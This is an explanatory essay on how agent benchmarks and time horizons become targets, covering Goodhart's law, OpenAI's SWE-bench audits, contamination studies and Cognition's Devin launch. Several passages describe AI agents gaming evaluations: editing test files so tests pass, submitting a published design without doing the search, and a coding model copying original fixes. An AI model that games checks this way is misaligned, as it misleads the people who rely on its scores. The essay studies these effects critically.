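# How benchmarks and time horizons for AI agents steer the companies that build them

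## How a measure of autonomous work becomes a target

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a terminal, web browser or code editor, until it judges the task done. People who follow AI progress want to know how much work agents can finish without human help, and they usually want a number. This may be the share of tasks an agent completes on a standard test, or its time horizon, which is the length of task it can manage, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Companies also announce milestones, such as an "automated researcher", that represent a certain amount of unaided work.

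The companies that build agents can also raise these numbers, since they train the models, choose which version to release, and set their own goals. Once a company tries to raise a number, that number may affect what the company builds, and it may no longer mean what it did before. These are separate effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### What an agent benchmark contains

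Suppose a calendar program shows every meeting on 29 February a day late. An agent receives a user's bug report and the program's code repository, the folder that holds its source files. The agent searches the files, finds a function that ignores leap years, rewrites two lines, runs the program and stops. A grading program then runs tests the agent has not seen. One enters a meeting on 29 February and checks that the right date appears on the screen, and the others check that the rest of the calendar still works. If every test passes, the agent has solved the task.

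A task like this is verifiable, meaning a program can check the result without a human judge. An agentic benchmark is a fixed set of such multi-step tasks, and an agent's score is usually the share it completes. Automatic checking makes the score easy to produce and repeat, but it leaves out whatever the tests do not cover, such as whether the next programmer will understand the repair.

A model by itself cannot open a file or run a command. It needs a harness, sometimes called a scaffold, which is the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs the loop of steps. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) describes a simple harness built around OpenAI's model GPT-5.5. Its three tools let the model send keystrokes to a terminal, open image files and declare the task complete. The model must write an analysis and plan with each batch of keystrokes, and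 the harness gives it a checklist of final checks before accepting that the task is complete. The paper tests this agent on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work that ranges from scientific computing to system administration. Changing the instructions, tools and control code, but not the model, raised the pass rate on one set of tasks from 62.5% to as much as 79.2%. A benchmark score therefore belongs to a model and a harness together, and a company can raise it by working on either.

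### Four routes from a score to a decision

A benchmark becomes a target most directly through training, because the automatic grader that produces its score can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. Developers call a task packaged with a grader for this purpose a training environment. Wang and colleagues cite a precedent from outside agent work, the benchmark IFBench, whose developers found that models trained on a small set of checkable instructions did poorly on new ones.

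A company can also use a score to decide which model version or harness to keep. This selection can go on for months without any change to the model itself. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a small experiment in which they gave three automatic tuning methods the same starting harness and the same budget. Each method proposed changes and chose which to keep based on results on one set of Terminal-Bench tasks. The researchers then ran the tuned harnesses on a wider set, made up of the original tasks and some new ones, before any further tuning.

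| Harness | Pass rate on the tasks used for tuning | Pass rate on the wider set |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned baseline | 62.5% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% |

All three methods raised the score they were optimising. GEPA, which here rewrote only the agent's instructions, ended below the baseline on the wider set. Its instructions had grown from 5 lines to 103, organised as lessons for particular tasks, and seemed to contain details copied from those tasks. Meta Harness, which edits the harness code, had fixed how the agent detects that a command has finished and how it handles badly formed tool calls. These fixes help on almost any task, and the gain carried over to the wider set. RELAI-VCL, which rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve, did best throughout.

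Wang and colleagues work for RELAI.ai, which makes RELAI-VCL. The sample also looks very small. Each task ran twice, and the percentages are consistent with only twelve tasks in the tuning set and twenty-two in the wider set. If so, GEPA succeeded on just one fewer run out of 44 than the baseline, and the task-specific lessons in its instructions are better evidence of overfitting than the gap in its score.

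A measure can also become a target through publicity. A company may quote a score to customers and investors, who then compare it with competitors' scores. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, observe that each new generation of language models is released with a table of benchmark results, and that the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified became a standard entry in those tables. Publishing a score gives the company a reason to want a higher one next time, which can influence which version of a model it selects. Landgrebe and Smith cite research showing that some providers privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where members of the public vote between anonymous answers, and published only the best variant's result.

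A company can also write a measure into its own commitments. If it sets a date for building a system that does research unaided, its staff work towards autonomy. Many safety policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. A threshold may instead give a company a reason to prefer a low score, if it wants to avoid applying those safeguards.

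### Goodhart's law

Economists ran into this problem in monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England as an adviser in 1968, and the Bank asked him to find out whether the public's demand for money followed incomes and interest rates predictably. In his memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalls that it did, both for a narrow definition of money, M1, and for a broad one, £M3, which also counts interest-bearing deposits. The Bank made £M3 its main measure of monetary conditions. It also used the finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending in 1971.

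Within a couple of years the equation for broad money had broken down. Lending and £M3 grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the equation predicted from incomes and interest rates, while the equation for M1 held. Goodhart attributed much of this to the new regime. Banks that were free to compete for deposits offered such high rates that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. His critics blamed loose monetary policy instead. Similar equations broke down in most developed countries in those years, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

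Charles Goodhart put the law now named after him in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists that paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law. The original version says that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people quote a later version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities.

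Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim. Goodhart described a tendency in the relationship between two quantities, while Strathern stated a rule that applies to every measure without exception. A related law by the psychologist Donald Campbell, arguably older than Goodhart's, adds that heavy use of an indicator distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Applied to AI agents, Campbell's addition concerns how benchmarks affect what companies build, rather than what the scores still mean.

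*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together. In its scheme, someone called the regulator has a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and so favors states of the world where M is high. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization destroys the statistical relationship between M and G. For a coding benchmark, G might be the ability to do software work in general and M the score.

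The *regressional* variant requires only an imperfect measure. If M equals G plus random noise, then selecting for high M also selects for favourable noise. A company that tests twenty versions of an agent and releases the top scorer has probably picked one whose runs also happened to go well. If ability and noise are both normally distributed and vary equally among the versions, the winner's expected lead in ability over the average version is half its measured lead. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that only an exact measure avoids this. It is also the mildest variant, because the top scorer still has the highest expected ability.

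In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Something similar could happen near a benchmark's ceiling if the only tasks left unsolved have faulty tests, because the last few points would then reward guesses about the tests rather than skill. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, calls this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can come suddenly as a system scales up.

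*Causal* failures arise when the regulator raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. A teacher who drills pupils in test-taking can raise their marks without teaching them much else, and a company that trained a model on a benchmark's published answers would raise the model's score without making it better at repairing other software. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies the effects of optimising a language model against an automatic judge of quality, gives a hypothetical example. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, the judge may learn to score longer answers higher, and optimisation will then produce longer answers that are no better.

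The *adversarial* variant requires another party with a different goal. In the standard story, which may be legend, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. An agent does the equivalent on a benchmark when it edits the test files so that the tests pass. A company can also be the adversary of investors who use scores to compare companies, if it publishes only its best result out of many.

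In 2022 the study of automatic judges set adversarial effects aside because its models were too weak to manipulate the judge, but warned that stronger ones might. By 2026 this had become an ordinary measurement problem. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records of agent runs on 15 benchmarks. In one of these benchmarks, AutoLab, a task was to design an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The task description pointed to a publicly documented best design with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that design with no recorded search of its own and received full marks. No rule forbade this, but the agent had not shown that it could find such a design itself, which the score was meant to measure.

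*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of errors between measure and goal. When very large errors are extremely rare, high scores still come mostly from real merit, but when the tail is long, a hard search for high scores is more likely to find the errors instead. In a benchmark, the closest equivalent to such a large error is a grader flaw that gives a failed task full marks.

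### Two tests

A measure is a target when someone with the power to change the system tries to raise its score. The evidence is in what companies do and write, such as training tasks modelled on the benchmark, a rule that keeps a harness change only if the score goes up, or a stated goal that names the measure. A rising score isn't evidence of this, since it would also rise if the company had simply built a better model and measured it afterwards. A score in a launch announcement isn't much evidence by itself either. The best evidence is a decision that would have been different if the score had been different, but outsiders seldom see such decisions. Wang and colleagues' experiment clearly meets this definition, because its tuning methods used benchmark results to choose between harnesses.

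As Shao and colleagues note, a score supports a claim about an ability only while success still requires that ability. Where they could, they compared the score an agent got through a shortcut with the score on the same task without it. The two differed by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison covered only cases where the auditors had already identified a shortcut, so the range does not estimate how inflated agent benchmarks are as a whole. A language model also made the initial attributions, though the researchers checked its citations against the records of each run.

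Another comparison uses new tasks of the same kind, though these may be harder. Wang and colleagues could allow for that because they also ran the untuned agent on the wider set. It lost about 6 points there, while GEPA's harness lost 16. Goodhart's own evidence also suggests comparing the targeted measure with a similar one that nobody targeted. In Britain, £M3 broke down while M1 did not over the same years.

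These comparisons have to be made after the fact, and may need repeating. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimising for a proxy makes it stop tracking the intended goal. The paper also calls for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI, but that conclusion needs further premises about how such systems would behave. The narrower claim is enough to imply that one clean result is a poor guarantee for the next year's models.

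A measure can become a target and still track the ability well. Meta Harness changed its agent according to a score, and the score rose because the agent had become more reliable. The agent beat the baseline by 11 points on the wider set. A benchmark can also mislead when nobody is trying to raise its score, because its tests are faulty or its answers have accidentally spread across the web and into training data. An inflated score fails to establish the ability, but it doesn't show that the ability is missing. Landgrebe and Smith concede this, even though they hold that human-level artificial intelligence is mathematically impossible and would gain from the opposite conclusion.

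## SWE-bench: a coding benchmark from launch to retirement

SWE-bench measures whether an AI system can fix problems in real software. Researchers from Princeton University and the University of Chicago released it in October 2023, when the best model they tried solved about 2% of its tasks. By early 2026, the best systems solved about 81% of a cleaned-up version. OpenAI, which had led the clean-up, then stopped reporting the score and asked other companies to do the same. Researchers have documented each stage well, so SWE-bench is a good case for studying how much of a rising score comes from improved ability.

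### How a task is built

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss open-source software. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an "issue" describing it. A programmer with a fix submits a "pull request", a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code.

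The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept the 2,294 tasks in which the fix made at least one failing test pass.

Each task works like the calendar repair described earlier. The model receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. Fail-to-pass tests check the repair itself, and pass-to-pass tests check that everything else still works. The repositories average 438,000 lines of code and the original fixes average 33 lines, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

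The score leaves out much of a programmer's job. Someone else has already chosen and described the problem. Nobody reads the new code, so a clumsy change counts as much as a good one, and the model never has to answer a reviewer. The tests come from the same pull request as the original fix and exist to check that particular fix, so a different solution that works equally well may fail them.

### From 2% to 81%

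| Date | Tasks | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench (2,294) | Claude 2 | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench (2,294) | Best agents on the leaderboard | 20% |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified (500) | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| About August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (500) | Best result | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified (500) | Best result | 80.9% |

The scores in these rows come from different setups. Claude 2 wrote its changes in a single attempt, using files that a search program picked because they seemed relevant to the issue. Even when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right files, it solved only 4.8% of the tasks. Later entrants worked as agents that could explore the repository, run code and try again. On SWE-bench Lite, a simpler subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

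The second change was to the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of what was wrong with the originals. An issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that the software ignores one of a function's settings. To pass, a solution had to print a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature is being phased out) with the exact wording that contributors had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

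OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI excluded it if any of them had a serious objection. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to choose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new benchmark, up from 16% on the original with the best open-source harness. The score rose partly because the new tasks were easier. Fewer than 10% would take an experienced engineer over an hour, against about 22% of the originals. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is what we would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

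Verified soon became a target. Companies reported their scores on it when they launched products, as the start-up Cognition had done with the original benchmark when it introduced its agent Devin. Teams submitted competing harnesses to a public leaderboard. Jimenez and colleagues had released 19,000 similar tasks for training alongside the original benchmark, and other developers later built similar training sets. OpenAI used the score in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its capability thresholds, as one sign of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy.

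### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

In the six months before the audit, the best score on Verified rose by only six points. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar slowdown on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores levelled off around 90%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model could hardly get past 93% without cheating. OpenAI suspected that Verified had a similar ceiling.

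OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task separately, and another team checked every problem they reported. In 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), the reviewers found faults in the tests or description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

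The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had tests that were too narrow. One task was to improve Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails immediately. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, checking for things the description left out. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three issues. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

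The 59.4% covers only tasks that o3 often failed, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. If OpenAI's reviewers were right, a model with no inside knowledge could hardly score above 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 tended to fail, the audit was also unlikely to find tests so lax that they pass wrong solutions.

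OpenAI's second concern was contamination. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, a fact that appears in Django's release notes.

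OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, over up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so a separate judge checked the strongest cases for hints that gave too much away. All three models reproduced some material from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from code that the original fix had removed, and Gemini recited a fix when given little more than the task's identifier. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many tasks each model could recall.

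OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software work and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its audit supports the narrower claim that the last few points on Verified had become hard to interpret, but OpenAI did not measure how much earlier gains had depended on memorization. OpenAI also competed on the benchmark it was judging. The news site The Decoder pointed out that contamination can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open-source models, which gives OpenAI a possible strategic reason to retire the test. No independent party has checked OpenAI's count of faulty tasks.

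In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues saw no cause for alarm about contamination, because most models did about as well on issues from that year as on older ones. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks. There is also independent evidence for the contamination. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which 32.67% of successful patches (the code changes that models submit) came from tasks where the issue text or comments already contained the solution. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues tested four models on Verified without giving them access to the repository. They showed each model a task's identifier and a few fragments of the issue, then revealed more of the issue step by step. Each model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and reproduced details of the actual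 fix or its tests on more than 18%.

### Two errors in one score

A single task can have both a faulty test, which lowers scores, and a leaked answer, which raises them. In the Django example, a programmer's correct fix could fail because it didn't add `edit_only`, but GPT-5.2 passed with the help of memorized information.

Suppose 82 of the 500 Verified tasks have tests that reject any solution lacking some hidden detail, while the other 418 are sound. An agent that can correctly repair 80% of each group writes correct fixes for 334 of the sound tasks and 66 of the faulty ones. The tests reject all 66, so the agent scores 334 out of 500, or 66.8%, about 13 points below its real ability.

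Now suppose the same agent has memorized some of the answers. It passes 31 of the faulty tasks because it recalls the hidden detail, as GPT-5.2 did on the 31 that OpenAI thought almost impossible. It also passes 35 sound tasks that it could not otherwise have solved, because it recalls the original fix. It now solves 400 tasks and scores exactly 80%, which happens to match its real ability. A rival that can repair 85% of the tasks but has memorized nothing would score about 71%, nine points lower. Apart from the 82 and the 31, these numbers are invented, but they show that scores would have become too high if OpenAI had repaired the tests and left the contamination alone.

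### The successor

SWE-bench Pro comes from the data company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, which are harder than those in Verified. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that developers were moving to Pro as their models neared the ceiling of Verified. OpenAI's contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. According to the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, as described in *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened Verified, Pro and a multilingual version for memorised problems and left those out of its headline scores.

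The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with a researcher making the final judgment, and this review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

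This time the reviewers also looked for tests that were too lax. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review found it in 4.1%. The other faults were overly strict tests, incomplete descriptions and misleading descriptions. OpenAI traces many of these faults to the source of the tasks. Contributors and maintainers work out a change through long discussions, so the issue, the code and the tests often do not match once someone turns them into a separate exercise.

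The best model scored 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten points came from broken tasks, where a pass may not be reliable evidence of coding ability. With the lower and higher counts of broken tasks, that minimum is about 8 or 14 points. Some of those passes may still be good work. OpenAI's reviewers didn't examine the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so they could have missed faults there. As with the first audit, OpenAI's count has not been independently checked.

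### What maintainers would accept

Even better tests would not show whether anyone would want the code. METR (2026), a research group in Berkeley that measures what AI agents can do, asked four active maintainers to judge this. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest, and all three projects supplied tasks for Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 tasks, written by five AI models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

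Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human fixes would score 100%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score, or 35 points below without the adjustment.

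Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code, or passed the tests without fixing the issue. METR found that Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but many of the additional patches fell short on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in quality.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The comparison also favoured the models, since maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include new tests. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human fixes. In an earlier study by METR (2025), researchers reviewed 15 patches that an agent had written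 for other projects. They estimated that the patches that passed the tests still needed 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original programmer had taken for the whole job.

METR's maintainers examined 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This finding is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely to be the cause. METR did not choose its patches at random, and a faulty test does not wrongly reject a patch that is incorrect anyway.

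### How much of the rise was ability

On the available evidence, SWE-bench scores mostly reflect ability, as long as ability means fixing a well-described bug in a popular Python project. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to remove the contaminated tasks and recalculate the scores. They counted a task as contaminated if the project was in the model's training data and the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. To test whether a project was in the training data, they asked the model to complete distinctive snippets of its code. On three open models with public training data, this method separated contaminated tasks from clean ones well, with few false alarms.

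| Model (release date) | Score on all 500 tasks | Score on the tasks judged clean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 47.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 (June 2024) | 62.8% | 51.8% |
| OpenAI o3 (April 2025) | 68.2% | 58.9% |
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | 76.8% | 70.1% |
| Doubao-Seed (May 2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% |

These are each model's best leaderboard results, calculated from Wu and colleagues' counts. Every model scores lower on the clean tasks, but the gain from GPT-4 to Doubao-Seed, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, is slightly larger on those tasks, at 62 points compared with 56. The relative drop also shrinks, from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models generalise better.

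That last inference is weaker than it looks. The method does not cover issue descriptions and discussions, and it could miss release notes like the ones GPT-5.2 seems to have remembered. If newer models had learned the "clean" answers from such sources, the gap would shrink without any gain in skill. The clean tasks also differ from model to model, and few are hard. Wu and colleagues emphasise that scores on tasks that take one to four hours fall by more than 20%, but for Doubao-Seed this means solving 9 of 25 clean tasks instead of the 11 or so that its overall rate would predict.

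Chen and colleagues disguised the tasks by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. The pass rates of four models on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. To check whether the changes had simply made the tasks harder, they made the same changes to tasks from after the models' release. Pass rates there held up, although the models needed more steps. The drop on Verified is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much familiarity raised these models' scores. The models included several small, cheap ones and none of the strongest. Some of that familiarity is legitimate, since a programmer who knows Django well is better at repairing it.

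The field gained six points in the six months before OpenAI's audit, and the choice of harness could account for a difference that large. Six of the ten best leaderboard entries that Wu and colleagues list use the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, with different harnesses, and their scores run from 70.4% to 76.8%. Reporting the best of several harnesses also selects partly for luck, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, though on 500 tasks the effect is probably small.

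The extremal variant better explains why the benchmark stopped being useful. When the best models solved a third of the tasks, faulty tests lowered every model's score without changing the ranking much. Once they solved 81%, few sound tasks remained unsolved, and a model that had seen the answers had an advantage on the faulty ones.

Contamination resembles the causal variant, but none of these studies shows that a company deliberately trained on the published fixes, and popular Python projects are ordinary training material for any coding model. There is at least one adversarial case. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the original fixes from the projects' records.

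The gap METR measured can be explained without a Goodhart effect, because SWE-bench did not measure code quality even at launch, when models solved 2% of the tasks and nobody had tuned anything to it. Optimisation could have widened the gap since then. METR found that the rate at which maintainers accepted solutions rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. But the uncertainty is large, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release.

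## What a benchmark score does in a model launch or a funding round

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced its coding agent Devin with a SWE-bench score. Investors valued the company at about $350 million, though it had almost no revenue. By December 2026 they valued it at $78 billion. Cognition is a useful case for studying what a score contributes when a company sells an agent or raises money, because its score, demonstration, revenue and valuations are all on record with dates.

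### Devin's 13.86%

Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, reported in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024) that Devin had solved 13.86% of the SWE-bench issues it attempted. He compared this with a previous best of 1.96%, and with 4.80% for the best model that had been told which files to edit.

The arithmetic is correct. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published three days later, gives 79 solved issues out of 570, a random sample of a quarter of the benchmark. Sampling error on 570 tasks is about three percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the lead.

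The comparison with rivals is weaker because both lower figures are Claude 2's single-attempt results. Devin could search the repository, run the code and try again for up to 45 minutes, and 72% of its successful runs took more than ten minutes. Cognition concedes that neither baseline is strictly comparable. Devin scored three or seven times as high, depending on the baseline, but neither ratio separates the model's contribution from the harness's. According to The Wall Street Journal's *A Peter Thiel-Backed AI Startup, Cognition Labs, Seeks $2 Billion Valuation* (2024), Cognition used OpenAI's models to build Devin, so the harness probably accounts for much of the lead, as it did for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite. Other teams could build harnesses too, and by August the best agents on the leaderboard had overtaken Devin's launch score.

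In its technical report, Cognition warned that Devin's underlying models had probably seen the benchmark's repositories in training. It deleted each project's later history so that Devin could not look up the fix, and inspected the successful runs by hand for copying. It also pointed out a Django task whose test requires the exact wording of an error message. OpenAI's reviewers counted faults of this kind two years later.

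In a side experiment, Cognition gave Devin the hidden tests for 100 issues, and it solved 23% of the issues. The company called this a natural way for engineers and agents to collaborate, with a person writing the test and the agent making it pass. The result could not be compared with other SWE-bench scores because no other system had seen the tests, so the headline number came from the setting with the least human involvement.

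Reference works for investors kept citing Devin's SWE-bench score for a long time. Contrary Research's company profile *Cognition* introduces Devin by its score of 13.9%, against 1.7% for GPT-4 and 4.8% for Claude 2. The profile also cites survey data from 2025, so it kept that score until at least 2025, when the leading agents were solving most of SWE-bench Verified.

### The Upwork video

Wu's announcement also claimed that Devin could do real jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and a video showed it doing one. The client had asked for written instructions for running a set of image-recognition models on a rented Amazon server. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* recounts that Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which does not mention the instructions, and told it to figure things out. Devin wrote and debugged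 some code, but one of the errors it fixed was in a file it had created.

Carl Brown, a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a rebuttal that April. He did the client's job in 36 minutes, according to ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*, while Devin spent six hours and failed. Brown accused Cognition of misrepresenting what Devin could do, but in Futurism's *Blame Devin* he also called what it did "kind of impressive".

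The research group Answer.AI later spent a month testing Devin on 20 tasks. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Hamel reports 14 failures, three successes and three inconclusive results, with no pattern that would have let the team predict which tasks would work. The 15% success rate is close to the SWE-bench figure, though this may be a coincidence because the sample was tiny and the tasks were different. Still, anyone who read the SWE-bench score literally would have expected Devin to fail most of the time, while the phrase "first AI software engineer" gave the opposite impression.

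Gergely, in *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, made this objection within days of the launch, noting that Devin had solved only about one issue in seven. He also offered a commercial explanation for the claim. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had more than 1.3 million users paying about $20 a month, so developers had little reason to switch to a start-up's assistant. Promising to replace engineers was one of the few ways left for a start-up to get noticed. If he is right, competition pushed Cognition to claim that Devin could work unaided, and SWE-bench provided a score it could cite in support.

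### From $350 million to $78 billion

| Date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $350 million | Almost none | – |
| April 2024 | $2 billion | Almost none | – |
| Early 2025 | About $4 billion | About $1 million (late 2024) | – |
| September 2025 | $10.2 billion | About $73 million (mid-2025, Devin only) | 140 |
| May 2026 | $26 billion | $492 million | 53 |
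| September 2026 | $48 billion | Almost $900 million | 53 |
| December 2026 | $78 billion | Over $1.4 billion | 56 |

The $2 billion figure comes from *Cognition Labs Claims $2B Valuation After 6 Months and $175M Investment* (2024), and the two for 2025 come from Bloomberg's *Cognition AI Reaches $10 Billion Valuation With New Funding* (2025). The Tech Portal's *AI coding startup Cognition secures $1Bn in funding at $26Bn valuation* (2026) gives the revenue up to May 2026, and Cognition announced the last two rounds in *Do it all with Devin* (2026) and *Cognition at $78B* (2026). Annualised revenue, or "run rate", is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it is accurate for the year only if customers keep spending at the same pace. The ratio for September 2025 is too high because the revenue figure excludes Windsurf, a coding start-up that Cognition bought that year. The Tech Portal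 also reports a run rate of only $37 million around May 2025. That is consistent with $73 million in mid-2025 only if revenue doubled within weeks or the two figures measure different things.

In spring 2024, Cognition's valuation rose almost sixfold within weeks of Devin's launch. The evidence shows only that the score and the valuation rose together. Devin's score arrived alongside the videos, heavy press coverage and a founding team with ten gold medals from international programming contests. Some investors told The Wall Street Journal that Devin was a major leap and could lead to widespread automation of software work, but they did not say what had convinced them. The venture capitalist David Sacks, quoted by Mollman (2024) in *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation*, thought Devin would "demo really well" but questioned how well it would cope with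 existing code, which SWE-bench tests. The new round went ahead even though, according to The Information, Cognition had appeared to flub its launch.

A high SWE-bench score was not necessary for raising money or winning customers, as other AI companies made similar jumps at the time without one. Mistral, a French model developer, had reached a valuation of $2 billion in December 2023, about seven times its value the previous summer. Magic, a direct rival of Cognition, raised $117 million in February 2024 to build what it called a superhuman software engineer, though Gergely had seen neither a product nor a demonstration from it. Copilot's subscriptions grew by 30% in one quarter, and Gergely attributes its lead to an early start and its connection to GitHub.

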